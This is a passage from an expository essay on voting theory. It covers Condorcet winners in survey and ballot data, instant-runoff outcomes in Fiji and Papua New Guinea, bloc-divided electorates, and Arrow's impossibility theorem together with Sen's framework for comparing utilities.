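(Mixed systems fill some seats by plurality in districts and others from party lists.) In about a fifth of the presidential elections, then, more people preferred a particular rival to the new president than preferred the new president to that rival. This figure is rough because it comes from only 41 elections. Barbaro and Kurella's 90 percent confidence interval for how often the Condorcet winner comes first runs from 67 to 88 percent. Coming first matters less under proportional representation, since parties usually govern in coalitions. In the Netherlands in 2010, the Condorcet winner was D66,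 the sixth-largest party, with 7 percent of the vote.

Barbaro and Kurella treated each country as a single constituency and compared national parties, so the reassuring results in the plurality column don't show how plurality works in districts, where it is actually used. A party that most people in the country like could still lose many districts to candidates whom most local voters oppose, and this method would miss every such case.

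Several parties did well despite losing every head-to-head comparison. The Swiss People's Party won the largest share of the vote in 2011. In Germany in 2017, the far-right AfD became the third-largest group in parliament, ahead of three parties that would each have beaten it. The only such case among presidents was Vicente Fox, who won Mexico's 2000 election. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, who would have beaten every other candidate head to head, came third.

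The Mexican case is doubtful. Barbaro and Kurella's *Electronic supplementary material to ’On the Prevalence of Condorcet’s Paradox’* (2025) lists Fox's own coalition, the Alliance for Change, as the Condorcet winner of the same year's parliamentary election. It also lists Lai Ching-te as winning every comparison in Taiwan's 2004 presidential election, twenty years before he first ran for president, so at least some of its names are wrong. Without Fox, the study would have no example of a president who lost to every rival.

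Which party is the Condorcet loser also depends on how one treats missing ratings. Placing unrated parties last hurts small and regional ones, which may be why the Bloc Québécois, which runs only in Quebec, is the Condorcet loser in all six Canadian elections. When Barbaro and Kurella replaced missing ratings with each party's median rating instead, they still found hardly any cycles, but they acknowledge that the Condorcet winner can change. The finding that cycles are rare is therefore firmer than the percentages in the table.

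The ratings need to be sincere. Barbaro and Kurella assume that they are, since respondents gain nothing by misreporting them, and in a German survey that asked for both ratings and rankings, the two agreed closely. But the interviews took place after the elections, and if some people had warmed to the winner by then, the surveys would understate opposition.

### Rankings taken from ballots

Places that already vote with ranked ballots provide rankings that people gave when it counted. McCune and Wilson collected ballots from 325 Australian, 1,128 Scottish and 401 American elections and asked how often instant-runoff elects the least popular candidate. Since instant-runoff can't elect a Condorcet loser, they used four other meanings of "least popular":

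- The Borda loser has the lowest Borda score.
- The Bucklin loser has the fewest first and second choices combined or, if someone has a majority of first choices, the fewest first choices. The name comes from a voting method that some American cities used in the early twentieth century.
- The candidate with the most last places.
- The candidate with the lowest total utility.

In the town, A is the least popular candidate in the first three senses. A has the lowest Borda score, the most last places, and the fewest first and second choices combined (40, compared with 60 for C and 100 for B). In the fourth sense, A is the least popular under the utilities of set I, but C is the least popular under those of set II.

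McCune and Wilson looked only at elections with three candidates, so in larger fields they ran the instant-runoff eliminations until three were left. Many voters had ranked only one of those three. McCune and Wilson completed these ballots by assuming that, for example, voters who ranked only A divided between B and C in the same proportions as A's other supporters. With the ballots completed in this way, instant-runoff elected the least popular candidate this often:

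| | Borda loser | Bucklin loser | Most last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (325 elections) | 0.3% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Scotland (1,128) | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| United States (401) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 2.7% |

Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats at once, so the table uses a version of the data that keeps one candidate per party, which makes these elections more like single-seat races. The results also depend heavily on the completed ballots. With the ballots as cast, the number of Bucklin losers elected falls from 11 to none in Australia and from nine to two in the United States. The true number depends on what voters who ranked only one candidate thought of the others. They may have been indifferent, may not have known enough to say, or may have just stopped writing.

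One of the two American cases was a real majority cycle. In a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis, Yusra Arab would have beaten Cam Gordon, Gordon would have beaten Robin Worlobah, and Worlobah would have beaten Arab. Gordon had the fewest first choices of the three and was eliminated, and Worlobah then beat Arab in the final round by 4,056 votes to 4,037. Such elections are rare in ballot data as well as in surveys. McCune and Wilson found a Condorcet winner in more than 99 percent of both their real and their simulated elections.

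Ballots don't record utilities, so McCune and Wilson had to simulate elections to study the fourth meaning. They placed three candidates and 4,001 voters at random on a line or a plane, had each voter rank the candidates from nearest to furthest, and repeated this 100,000 times for each arrangement. A voter's utility for a candidate was the negative of the distance between them. A given distance therefore matters equally to every voter, which rules out cases like the cemetery election, where one group has much more at stake than the rest.

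Polarization had the largest effect. When most voters clustered around the middle of a line, instant-runoff elected the Borda loser in 1.7 percent of elections and the candidate with the lowest total utility in 0.2 percent. When the voters formed two equal camps, these rates rose to 8.9 and 0.7 percent. On a plane with voters polarized in both directions, they reached 12.1 and 2.7 percent. Many of these cases began with a center squeeze. On a line with complete ballots, however, instant-runoff can never elect the Bucklin loser or the candidate with the most last places. With three candidates on a line, more than half of the voters rank the candidate with the most last places last, and instant-runoff never elects a candidate whom a majority ranks last.

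McCune and Wilson then gave each voter a 35 percent chance of ranking only a first choice, about the typical rate in competitive American elections. In the most polarized of the arrangements above, instant-runoff elected the candidate with the lowest total utility 21 percent of the time, up from 2.7 percent. But when each unranked candidate received half a point, it elected the Borda loser in only 0.3 percent of elections, down from 12.1 percent. Incomplete rankings had made bad winners almost eight times as common by the utilitarian measure, but a researcher who could see only the ballots would have concluded that they had made bad winners rarer.

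Plurality did far worse than instant-runoff on total utility in the same kind of simulation. McCune and Wilson add that plurality elects Condorcet losers at a much higher rate than any other commonly studied method for ranked ballots. Methods that elect the Condorcet winner did slightly better than instant-runoff on total utility, with a larger advantage in highly polarized electorates. They also never elect the Borda loser when ballots are complete.

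On the Borda measure, plurality did surprisingly well in polarized electorates. Usually two of the three candidates came from one camp and one from the other, and the lone candidate won because nobody split that camp's vote. If the camps are equal, the lone candidate is first on half of the ballots and, at worst, last on the rest. Their Borda score is therefore at least average, and at least one of the two rivals scores no higher. In the town, the religious camp is smaller, and its lone candidate wins under plurality with the lowest Borda score of the three.

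## Electorates divided into religious, ethnic or ideological blocs

Vote splitting does the most damage when voters form blocs, groups whose members rank all of their own side's candidates above everyone else's. In the American races of November 2026, no one could tell from the count how the third candidate's voters would have divided between the top two. In the town, supporters of each secular candidate clearly prefer the other secular candidate to anyone from the other side, because the religious divide matters more to them than anything that separates their two candidates.

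In an electorate like this, the plurality winner can depend on which side runs fewer candidates. A wins in the town because the secular side runs two candidates. If the religious side also ran two and each side's votes divided evenly, each religious candidate would get 20 votes and each secular candidate 30, so a secular candidate would win. The religious side has two-thirds as many voters as the secular side, so with even splits it wins whenever the secular side runs more than one and a half times as many candidates. Because the winner can change without any voter changing their mind, the smaller side has a reason to encourage new candidates among its opponents.

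### The mutual majority condition

Voting theorists have a condition that rules out such results. If more than half of the voters rank every candidate in some set above every candidate outside it, the winner must come from that set, even if those voters disagree about the order within it. In the town, 60 voters rank both B and C above A, so the condition requires B or C to win. Plurality violates it by electing A.

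If the set contains just one candidate, the condition requires a majority's first choice to win. The Borda count, as shown earlier, fails this version. If the set contains all candidates but one, the condition requires that an absolute majority loser never win.

Instant-runoff voting always satisfies the condition. Each ballot from the majority counts for a candidate in the set as long as any of them remain. If only one remains, that candidate holds all of these ballots, more than half of the total, and so can't finish last. Minimax satisfies the condition whenever there is a Condorcet winner, because everyone in the set beats everyone outside it head to head. It can fail when a cycle leaves no Condorcet winner. In the earlier example where Minimax elects a Condorcet loser, the same five of the nine voters may all rank that candidate last.

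The condition prevents the secular voters from losing because they are divided, but it ignores the religious voters' preference for B over C. It would allow C to win even under set I, where C's total utility is 330 points below B's. Under set II, it rules out A, who has the highest total.

### Chile, Egypt and Papua New Guinea

In 1970, Salvador Allende, a Marxist who led the left-wing coalition Popular Unity, won the most votes in Chile's presidential election, with 36.6 percent. The conservative Jorge Alessandri got 35.3 percent and the Christian Democrat Radomiro Tomic 28.1 percent. According to an article in the collection *Chile*, fewer than 40,000 votes out of three million separated the first two. Because no one had a majority, Congress had to choose between them. It chose Allende, although his coalition held only 80 of the 200 seats.

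The Brazilian writer Plinio Corrêa de Oliveira (1971), in *In Chile, a Tie Under Pressure*, added Alessandri's votes to Tomic's to show that most Chileans had not chosen a Marxist government. He was right, since 63 percent voted for someone other than Allende. But Allende's and Tomic's votes add up to an even larger majority, 65 percent, that didn't choose Alessandri. Neither sum shows whether Tomic's voters preferred Allende or Alessandri. Alessandri would have needed about 52 percent of them to beat Allende head to head. Another article in *Chile* describes supporters of Allende and Tomic embracing and dancing through Santiago after the result, and Tomic visiting Allende's home to congratulate him. Many Tomic voters evidently didn't see Allende as the worst outcome, though a crowd in the capital is a poor sample of the country.

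The case that most voters preferred Tomic to Allende is stronger. Tomic would have needed about 62 percent of Alessandri's voters, and probably no more than a third of them would have chosen a Marxist over a Christian Democrat. Tomic would also have beaten Alessandri with about 60 percent of Allende's voters. Tomic may therefore have been the Condorcet winner despite coming last, but this is inferred from the candidates' politics, because the ballots did not record second choices.

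In the first round of Egypt's 2012 presidential election, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood got 24.8 percent of the vote and Ahmed Shafiq, a former prime minister under the old regime, got 23.7 percent, according to Oxford Business Group's *Swinging the vote*. The next three candidates, Hamdeen Sabahi, Abdel Moneim Aboul Fotouh and Amr Moussa, together got 49.3 percent, but only the top two went through to the runoff. Morsi won it by 51.7 percent to 48.3.

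The runoff is direct evidence that more voters preferred Morsi to Shafiq than the reverse, so Morsi was probably not the Condorcet loser. Whether a majority would have preferred one of the three eliminated candidates can only be inferred. FairVote's *Lessons Learned from Egypt's Presidential Runoff*, which promoted ranked ballots as a replacement for the existing system, argued that they would probably have moved votes toward Sabahi. Smith (2013), who campaigns to replace the system with one in which voters score the candidates, blamed it for what seemed an undemocratic result. Between the rounds, the Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, wrote that no one could know how the eliminated candidates' voters would respond. Egyptians had never had a real choice of president, so there were no past voting patterns to consult, and neither Sabahi nor Aboul Fotouh would endorse anyone.

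It isn't clear who belonged to which bloc. Brookings' *Egypt's Difficult Choice* places Aboul Fotouh with Sabahi in a revolutionary camp and Moussa with Shafiq in an old-regime camp. But Aboul Fotouh was also a moderate Islamist from the Brotherhood, so Morsi may have been the second choice of many of his voters. If Moussa's voters leaned toward Shafiq, instant-runoff voting could have produced the same final between Morsi and Shafiq.

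Papua New Guinea has used both plurality and instant-runoff voting. Its voters divide into many small clans, and The Tally Room's *Winning candidate vote shares in Papua New Guinea* counts an average of more than 30 candidates per seat in recent elections. In 2002, the last general election under plurality, the median winner got 16 percent of the vote. The country then adopted limited preferential voting, an instant-runoff method in which each voter ranks exactly three candidates. A ballot leaves the count once all three are eliminated, and the winner needs more than half of the remaining ballots. The median winner's share rose, but even after transfers it was only 31 percent of all votes cast in 2017, according to Devpolicy Blog (2021).

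The fullest study of the change, *What has limited preferential voting changed in Papua New Guinea?* (Wood, Laveil and Kabuni, 2022), covers 199 contests from 2012 and 2017 that had usable data. The leader on first choices won 74 percent of them and lost the rest once later choices were counted. Loujaya Toni won the city of Lae in 2012 after placing fifth on first choices. In 2017 the governing party, the People's National Congress, led on first choices in about 40 seats but won only 29. Wood and colleagues suggest that people gave their first choice to relatives or to candidates likely to help them, and used the other two to oppose an unpopular government. A plurality ballot records only one choice, so it would have hidden that opposition.

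For the typical seat, though, even these ballots don't show which of the two finalists most voters preferred. If 31 percent of voters backed the winner and somewhat fewer backed the runner-up, about 40 percent or more ranked neither. Those voters preferred three other candidates to the winner, but they didn't indicate a preference between the finalists.

### Horowitz's case for ranked ballots

Ranked ballots might change how politicians behave as well as who wins. In *Electoral Systems and Their Goals*, the political scientist Donald Horowitz (2003) argued that they can reward compromise between ethnic or religious groups. A party can win a four-way plurality race with 26 or 30 percent of the vote, so it can ignore everyone outside its own group. Instant-runoff voting, which Horowitz calls the alternative vote, requires more than half. When there are many parties, few can reach that alone,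 so they have a reason to trade second choices before the election. Voters won't give their second choice to a candidate from another group who threatens them, so these trades should favor moderates. Horowitz thinks coalitions formed this way will last longer than those formed after an election merely to reach a majority of seats.

The argument holds only if districts are mixed and the larger group has more than one party, so that its parties compete for the minority's second choices. Horowitz expected the method to work in Sri Lanka even in districts where the Tamil minority made up only 10 to 12 percent of the voters.

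In the town, A always reaches the final round, so B and C gain nothing by courting the religious voters' second choices. Only A has a reason to appeal to voters across the divide, since A would win if 11 of C's 25 supporters ranked A above B. If the town instead had 25 religious voters, 40 voters for B and 35 for C, A would drop out first and the religious voters' second choices would decide the election. B would need 11 of them and C 16, so both would have a strong reason to promise the religious voters something.

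### Fiji

Fiji tested Horowitz's argument on a national scale. Its population was about 52 percent indigenous Fijian and 44 percent Indian. A coup in 1987 had brought an indigenous Fijian regime to power, and a new constitution ten years later introduced instant-runoff voting to encourage cooperation between the two groups. Of the 71 seats in parliament, 46 were communal seats, each elected by voters from one ethnic group, and 25 were open to all voters.

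In Fiji's 1999 election, two multi-ethnic coalitions competed, and Mahendra Chaudhry of the Fiji Labour Party became the country's first Indian prime minister. The election looked like a success at first, and Horowitz wrote that the electoral incentives had had a powerful effect. *Does the Alternative Vote Foster Moderation in Ethnically Divided Societies?* (Fraenkel and Grofman, 2006) gives a much less favorable account. Labour won 37 seats with less than 2 percent of indigenous Fijians' first choices. The moderate coalition that had negotiated the constitution suffered a heavy defeat. Its main indigenous party led on first choices in 18 seats but won only eight.

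Much of this came from deals among party officials. About 92 percent of voters chose to tick one party instead of ranking the candidates, and their ballots then followed a ranking that party had filed in advance. In Lami, a seat where only 20 percent of voters were Indian, Labour won on the seventh preferences of an indigenous nationalist party that had put the governing party and its ally last. These transfers show which opponents party leaders most wanted to defeat, but they are weak evidence of how voters themselves would have ranked the other parties.

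A year after the election, indigenous extremists led by George Speight overthrew Chaudhry's government. In the 2001 election, an indigenous party with almost no Indian support became the largest in parliament, and Speight won a seat while in prison. Moderate parties got 21.3 percent of first choices but only three seats. In eight of the 12 open seats that the largest party won on transfers, the deciding votes came from moderate parties, which had often ranked it second to last and Labour last.

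Fraenkel and Grofman had already shown how this could happen in a model with one radical and one moderate party on each side. They assumed that voters fit on a line from radical Indian to radical Fijian. Suppose 30 percent rank the radical Fijian party first, then the moderate Fijian, moderate Indian and radical Indian parties. Another 21 percent have the same order but put the moderate Fijian party first. On the other side, 34 percent rank the moderate Indian party first and the radical one second, 15 percent do the reverse, and both of these groups put the moderate Fijian party third. The count goes as follows:

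| Party | First count | Second count | Third count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical Indian | 15 | out | |
| Moderate Indian | 34 | 49 | 49 |
| Moderate Fijian | 21 | 21 | out |
| Radical Fijian | 30 | 30 | 51 |

The radical Fijian party wins, although 55 percent of voters put a moderate party first. The moderate Fijian party would have beaten the radical one by 70 to 30 and the moderate Indian one by 51 to 49, so this is a center squeeze within a bloc. Plurality would have elected a moderate from the smaller bloc. The result satisfies the mutual majority condition, since 51 percent rank the two Fijian parties above all others. That condition determines which bloc wins but does not protect a bloc's moderates from its radicals.

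Fraenkel and Grofman conclude that instant-runoff voting reliably favors moderates only if most voters already support them and voters rank parties by their positions on ethnic issues. In Fiji's 1999 election, many voters didn't rank parties this way, because Labour's coalition united parties that wanted to remove the government. In 2001, after the coup, most voters in both ethnic groups backed radicals. Fraenkel and Grofman argue that moderates would have done better in both elections under proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes.

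Horowitz had complained before the 1999 election that too few seats were open and that too many of those were lopsided. Fraenkel and Grofman answer that only two of the 25 open seats had a minority below 15 percent, and that 70 percent of transferred votes crossed ethnic lines in 1999 and 47 percent in 2001. A weakness in their case is how they classify the parties. They count Labour as radical, partly because its supporters were the more militant Indians, although Chaudhry had signed the constitutional compromise and campaigned on living costs. On this classification, half of all transfers in 1999 went from moderate to radical parties, and most of those crossed ethnic lines. If Labour counted as moderate, the 1999 election would fit Horowitz's argument much better. The 2001 result doesn't depend on Labour's label in the same way, because the main winner was an indigenous hard-line party.

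The two sides never resolved their dispute. In *The merits of Neo-Downsian modeling of the alternative vote*, Fraenkel and Grofman (2007) accused Horowitz of retreating from earlier claims and exaggerating the evidence from other countries. They also thought the voting method played a part in the events leading to the 2000 coup. This is harder to establish than the method's failure to help moderates, because Fiji had already had a coup in 1987, before it adopted the method.

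### Reilly's defense

The political scientist Benjamin Reilly has defended preferential voting mainly with evidence from Papua New Guinea, where no group comes close to a majority. Fraenkel and Grofman exclude such fragmented societies from their model, so Fiji's failure doesn't refute him. Wood and colleagues report Reilly's finding that elections before independence, under an earlier preferential method, were more cooperative and less violent than those under plurality. The first by-elections after the 2002 return to preferential voting were also calmer. Supporters of different candidates could campaign in each other's areas because they were asking only for second and third choices. Reilly also collected favorable accounts from local observers and officials, and notes that later choices change the winner more often in Papua New Guinea than in most countries with similar methods.

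The record since then is mixed. About 100 people died in violence around the 2002 election. Deaths fell in 2007, when the government and foreign donors made a special effort to prevent violence, but more than 200 people died in 2017, nearly 70 of them during the campaign. Wood and colleagues still think, very tentatively, that plurality would have been worse, because crime had risen and members of parliament controlled far more money than before. They found no clear sign that members were serving more of their constituents, since sitting members lost their seats about as often as they had over the long run. They advised Papua New Guinea to keep the method but advised the neighboring Solomon Islands, which is similar, not to adopt it.

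Reilly himself has said that some promoters oversold the reform. There is stronger evidence that candidates sometimes cooperate because they need voters' later choices than that ranked ballots would calm a violent country.

### The permanent minority

Even a method that always respects the majority can leave a bloc without influence. Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, warns that an ethnic party with a majority can dominate the minorities "seemingly in perpetuity". If 55 of a country's 100 voters belong to one bloc and 45 to the other, and the country votes on ten yes-or-no questions on which the blocs disagree, the smaller bloc loses all ten votes.

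Now suppose that getting their way on a question is worth 1 point of utility to each voter, except that the tenth question, on the language of the schools, is worth 10 points to each of the 45. When the majority wins any of the first nine questions, its voters gain 55 points and the others lose 45, so total utility rises. When it wins the tenth, its voters still gain 55 but the others lose 450. If the 45 won only that vote, total utility would be 395 points higher, and the majority would still win the other nine.

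In a divided country, the same 45 people lose all ten votes. Such a run of losses would be very unlikely if majorities shifted from one question to the next. If 101 voters chose sides by tossing a coin on each question, a given voter would lose about 46 percent of the votes and lose all ten about once in 2,300 times.

Ranked ballots can't help, because each question has only two answers and the majority wins under any rule that meets May's conditions. The mutual majority condition has the same effect when the country elects ten officials. If the 55 rank their own side's candidates on top, all ten offices must go to that side. Plurality would let the 45 win now and then, but only where the majority happened to run too many candidates, which might have nothing to do with what the minority cares about most. (Storable votes, which people can save for the questions that matter most to them, are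 one possible remedy.)

Arend Lijphart, a political scientist who, like Horowitz, advised Fiji's constitutional commission, questions whether one side should win at all. In *Majority rule in theory and practice*, Lijphart (1991) contrasts two views of who should govern when the people disagree. One is that the majority should govern, and the other is that as many people as possible should. The second view leads to what he calls consensus democracy, with broad coalitions, proportional representation and constitutional limits on the majority. He compared 25 democratic regimes and found that only New Zealand and, to a lesser extent, the United Kingdom came close to pure majority rule. Even those two made exceptions for their deepest divisions. New Zealand reserved seats for Māori, and Britain introduced proportional representation for most elections in Northern Ireland.

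If the town elected a council of 20 by proportional representation, A's party would get eight seats, B's seven and C's five. The town would no longer have to decide which candidate the electorate preferred. But the 12 secular councillors could still outvote the eight religious ones on everything, so the religious voters could be a permanent minority. Lijphart (2004), in *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies*, therefore recommends other measures alongside proportional elections, including a cabinet in which the groups must share power, federalism, and publicly funded schools that religious groups run themselves. In the ten-question example, if each bloc chose the language of its own schools, the majority would no longer decide the most important question.

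Some power-sharing systems also give minorities a veto, which Horowitz argues can make a country very hard to govern. In the example, if the 45 preferred the status quo on every question, a general veto would let them block the other nine proposals too. Horowitz cites severe deadlock under such arrangements in Belgium and Bosnia. Majorities rarely agree to these arrangements except when weak, and may abandon them later, as the Greek Cypriots did in 1963. Horowitz counts only about 20 countries that adopted any form of power sharing, including the kind he favors, out of 78 in Asia, Africa, Eastern Europe and other regions that had serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. Between four and six of the 20 sustained it reasonably well.

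Lijphart doubts that ranked ballots add much incentive to compromise, because parties with similar views can already agree not to run against each other under plurality. Malaysia partly supports his view, since Malay, Chinese and Indian parties formed a coalition there in the 1950s and exchanged votes in mixed districts under plurality. Horowitz uses Malaysia to show how such cooperation decays. Over time, the Malay party influenced the drawing of districts to give Malay voters more weight, and it needed the other groups less. The coalition's Chinese and Indian parties won 40 seats in 2004 and 11 in 2013.

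## Arrow's theorem and comparisons between people

The ten-question example put everyone's points on one scale, so one bloc's losses could outweigh the other's gains. Kenneth Arrow doubted that such a scale meant anything. In 1951 he published a study of what a society can do with rankings alone and proved that no method of combining them satisfies a short list of conditions that each seem mild.

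Rankings don't record strength of preference, because any change to a voter's utilities that keeps their order produces the same ballot. Squaring all of a voter's numbers or adding a million to each leaves the ballot the same. The town's sets I and II differ only by changes of this kind.

### The five conditions

Arrow wanted a rule that turns every profile of rankings into a social ranking of all the candidates, possibly with ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in what has become their standard form:

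- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile. If ties are allowed, a voter can rank three candidates in 13 ways, so even three voters can produce 2,197 profiles.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, so society never prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter ranks x above y, so does society.
- Nondictatorship: no voter is so powerful that society ranks x above y whenever that voter does, for every pair and whatever the others want.
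- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the social order of x and y depends only on how voters order x and y. Moving a third candidate up or down the ballots can't change it.

With three or more candidates, no rule meets all five conditions, but a rule can meet any four. Deciding each pair of candidates by majority vote violates only social ordering, because the results can form a cycle. The cycles disappear if an odd number of voters all fit on Duncan Black's left-right line, but a rule limited to such voters doesn't cover every profile. Ranking the candidates alphabetically violates only weak Pareto, copying one voter's ballot violates only nondictatorship, and the Borda count violates only IIA.

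### How one voter ends up deciding

The proof concerns decisive groups of voters. A group is decisive if, for every pair of candidates x and y, society ranks x above y whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else votes. The whole electorate is decisive by weak Pareto. The proof shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Because the electorate is finite, repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

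If a group gets its way on one pair of candidates when everyone else disagrees, it can get its way on every pair. Suppose that in some profile the group's members all prefer x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and society ranks x above y. By IIA, society must rank x above y whenever voters divide this way over the two. Now let the members rank x, y, z in that order, while everyone else puts y first and orders x and z however they like. Society ranks x above y, because voters divide over that pair as before, and y above z, because everyone does. It must therefore rank x above z. This holds however the outsiders order x and z, so by IIA society ranks x above z in any profile where all the members do. Similar arguments cover every other pair, which makes the group decisive.

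To see how a decisive group shrinks, suppose that the town's 60 secular voters are decisive, and consider a hypothetical set of rankings. 35 of the secular voters rank x, y, z, the other 25 rank y, z, x, and the 40 religious voters rank z, x, y. All 60 secular voters prefer y to z, so society ranks y above z. If society also ranks y above x, the 25 are decisive, because only they prefer y to x and power over one pair extends to every pair. If it doesn't, x is at least level with y and so above z. Only the 35 prefer x to z, so they are decisive for the same reason. Either way, a smaller group is decisive.

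These three rankings form a majority cycle. Arrow described his first version of the argument as "the Condorcet paradox restated" in a 1986 conversation transcribed in *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987). *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) develops the connection formally, following a recent proof by D'Antoni.

The proof relies mostly on IIA. At each step, IIA turns what society does in one invented profile into a rule for every profile in which voters divide the same way over that pair. Without it, society could side with the 25 in one profile and against them in the next because z's position had changed. Arrow told Kelly that looking only at the alternatives under consideration had seemed very natural, and that he might have been more disturbed if he had realized how crucial this condition was. At first he expected to find a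 rule with a different dictator for each pair of candidates. When he tried to construct one as an illustration, he discovered that a dictator over one pair must be a dictator over every pair.

### How the ballot and IIA each exclude strength

Ranked ballots exclude strength of preference even with only two candidates, when IIA has no effect. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, describes five kindergarten children, four of whom prefer x to y. Choosing x seems right until a messenger adds that the four shrugged, said they guessed x would be better, and asked to go back to playing, while x would cause the fifth child a crisis from which she would probably never recover. Pearce would now lean toward y, although no child's ranking has changed.

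With three or more candidates, rankings contain some indirect evidence of strength of preference, but a rule that satisfies IIA cannot use it. In the town, B leads A by 135 to 80 on the Borda count. Suppose the 40 religious voters move C from last place to second, and the 35 voters of bloc 2 move C from second place to last. Every voter still ranks A and B in the same order, but A now leads B by 115 to 95. One could defend the reversal by saying that the religious voters now rank a candidate between A and B, which suggests a wide gap, while the voters of bloc 2 no longer do. The economist Amartya Sen, in a passage that Pearce quotes, found such reasoning not entirely convincing. Several candidates may fall within a small gap, and a large gap may be empty because no candidate happens to fall within it. But Sen thought it not unreasonable to give the evidence some weight when better information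 is hard to get.

The Judgment of Solomon shows what such a rule leaves out. Two women claim a baby, and Solomon proposes to cut it in half. The first would rather lose the baby to her rival than see it die, while the second would rather see it die. Solomon gives it to the first. If the women had reacted the other way round, he would have given it to the second. His two real options are to give the baby to one woman or the other, and in both cases each woman's first choice is to have it herself, so IIA would require the same verdict. Pearce credits the example to the economist Piotr Dworczak.

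Arrow defended IIA with a story about a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on where voters ranked the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody's preferences change in this story, whereas IIA compares profiles in which they do. Pearce replies that how voters rank someone who can't be elected may still be informative about those who can. Arrow later added that nobody can observe preferences among unavailable options. But the political theorist Gerry Mackie noted that IIA also excludes available options. Under IIA, the social order of George W. Bush and Al Gore in 2000 must not depend on how voters ranked Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

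Pearce turns the theorem against the condition. Imagine an impartial observer who can rank the options for any profile, respects unanimous preferences and treats everyone alike. By Arrow's theorem, that observer must violate IIA, so the information it excludes is always of some use. On this reading, the theorem is a warning against throwing information away and no threat to democracy. The argument is persuasive about IIA, but it leaves open how much a ranking can reveal about strength. Arrow told Kelly that the problem he would most like to see solved was how to weaken IIA without dropping it completely. (Eric Maskin is among those who have since proposed a weaker version.)

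### Why Arrow left utilities out

The obvious way to add information is to let voters report utilities, but earlier work in economics had given Arrow a strong reason to avoid this. In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can establish that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, and that introspection reveals only one's own. In his view, someone who says that a poor man gains more from a pound than a rich man loses is making a value judgment, which economists could not present as science.

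Arrow wrote in 1951 that adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense". He thought that even if each voter's strength of preference could be measured, nobody could say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's opposite preference. He also doubted that strength of preference could be measured. He compared utility to temperature, whose scale scientists chose because it makes the gas laws simple. In his view, it makes no sense to ask whether a rise from 0 to 1 degree is as intense as a rise from 100 to 101, or whether equal steps on a utility scale are equally intense.

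Pearce accepts the point about degrees but thinks the analogy with temperature supports the other side. Water freezes at a definite temperature whichever scale one uses, and a person's satisfaction may be just as definite, though much harder to measure. Some differences in satisfaction also seem easy to compare roughly. An extra $10,000 a year would surely do more for a man who earns $1,000 than for the same man if he earned $20 million.

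Arrow's view softened over time. In 1977 he considered comparisons in which one person imagines being in another's position, but he worried that they deny something about the autonomy of individuals. In 1986 he described himself to Kelly as a would-be utilitarian who didn't know where the utilities were supposed to come from. "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add," he said. In a 2012 interview quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he accepted that his theorem doesn't cover ballots on which voters call each candidate good or bad, and that such ballots change "the nature of voting".

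### What may be known about utilities

In 1970 Sen found a way to study these doubts one at a time. He replaced each voter's ranking with a utility for every candidate, then asked how much of what the numbers seem to show is real. If only their order is real, any relabelling that keeps the order is harmless, and the social ranking must stay the same when someone relabels them. If more is real, fewer changes are harmless and the rule can respond to more. The main cases are:

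| What may be known | Changes to the numbers that make no difference | A statement that then has meaning | A rule that meets Arrow's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | Any change that keeps each voter's order | "This voter prefers A to B" | None |
| Gaps within a person | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a number, with both chosen separately for each voter | "This voter's gap between A and B is nine times the gap between B and C" | None |
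| Gaps comparable between people | Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number, and adding a separate number for each voter | "This voter gains more from A's victory over B than that voter loses" | Elect the candidate with the highest total utility |
| Levels comparable between people | Any order-preserving change, if it is the same for everyone | "This voter is worse off under A than that voter is under B" | Elect the candidate whose worst-off voter is best off |

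(IIA here means that the social order of two candidates depends only on voters' utilities for those two.)

The second row contains Sen's most important result for voting. Arrow's theorem still holds when we know the gaps within each person's preferences but can't compare them between people. In set II, a religious voter's utilities for A and B are 10 and 1. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 9 turns them into 1 and 0. A voter in bloc 2 has utilities of 8 and 10, which become 0 and 1 if we subtract 8 and divide by 2. These changes must not affect the outcome if only the gaps within each person's preferences carry information. So when the rule compares A with B, it has only a 1 and a 0 from each voter, which show which of the two the voter prefers but not by how much. A gap is large only relative to another gap. IIA rules out comparing it with the same voter's other gaps, and it can't be compared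 with other voters' gaps because there is no common scale.

Voters' levels of satisfaction can be comparable even when the gaps between levels are not. The rule in the last row follows an idea of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged institutions by how they treat the worst-off. It elects B in set I, where B's least satisfied voters are at 8 and each rival's are at 0. In set II it elects A, whose least satisfied voters are at 8, while B's are at 1 and C's at 0. Total utility picks the same winners in both sets, but the two rules can easily disagree. If one secular voter in set II gave A a 0 instead of an 8, A's total would fall only from 880 to 872 and A would still win on total utility, but the last rule would elect B because A's least satisfied voter would now be below B's.

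Macías's *Arrow theorem is an artifact of ordinal preferences*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, defends the popular claim that the theorem proves only that rankings aren't expressive enough. The title claims too much, because the second row of the table has more information than rankings provide and the impossibility is still there. It disappears when either gaps or levels can be compared between people. Even letter grades depend on such a comparison. If an odd number of voters grade the candidates, ranking the candidates by their median grade satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, Michael Morreau showed that when voters may have very different standards for each grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings.

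### From comparable gaps to total utility

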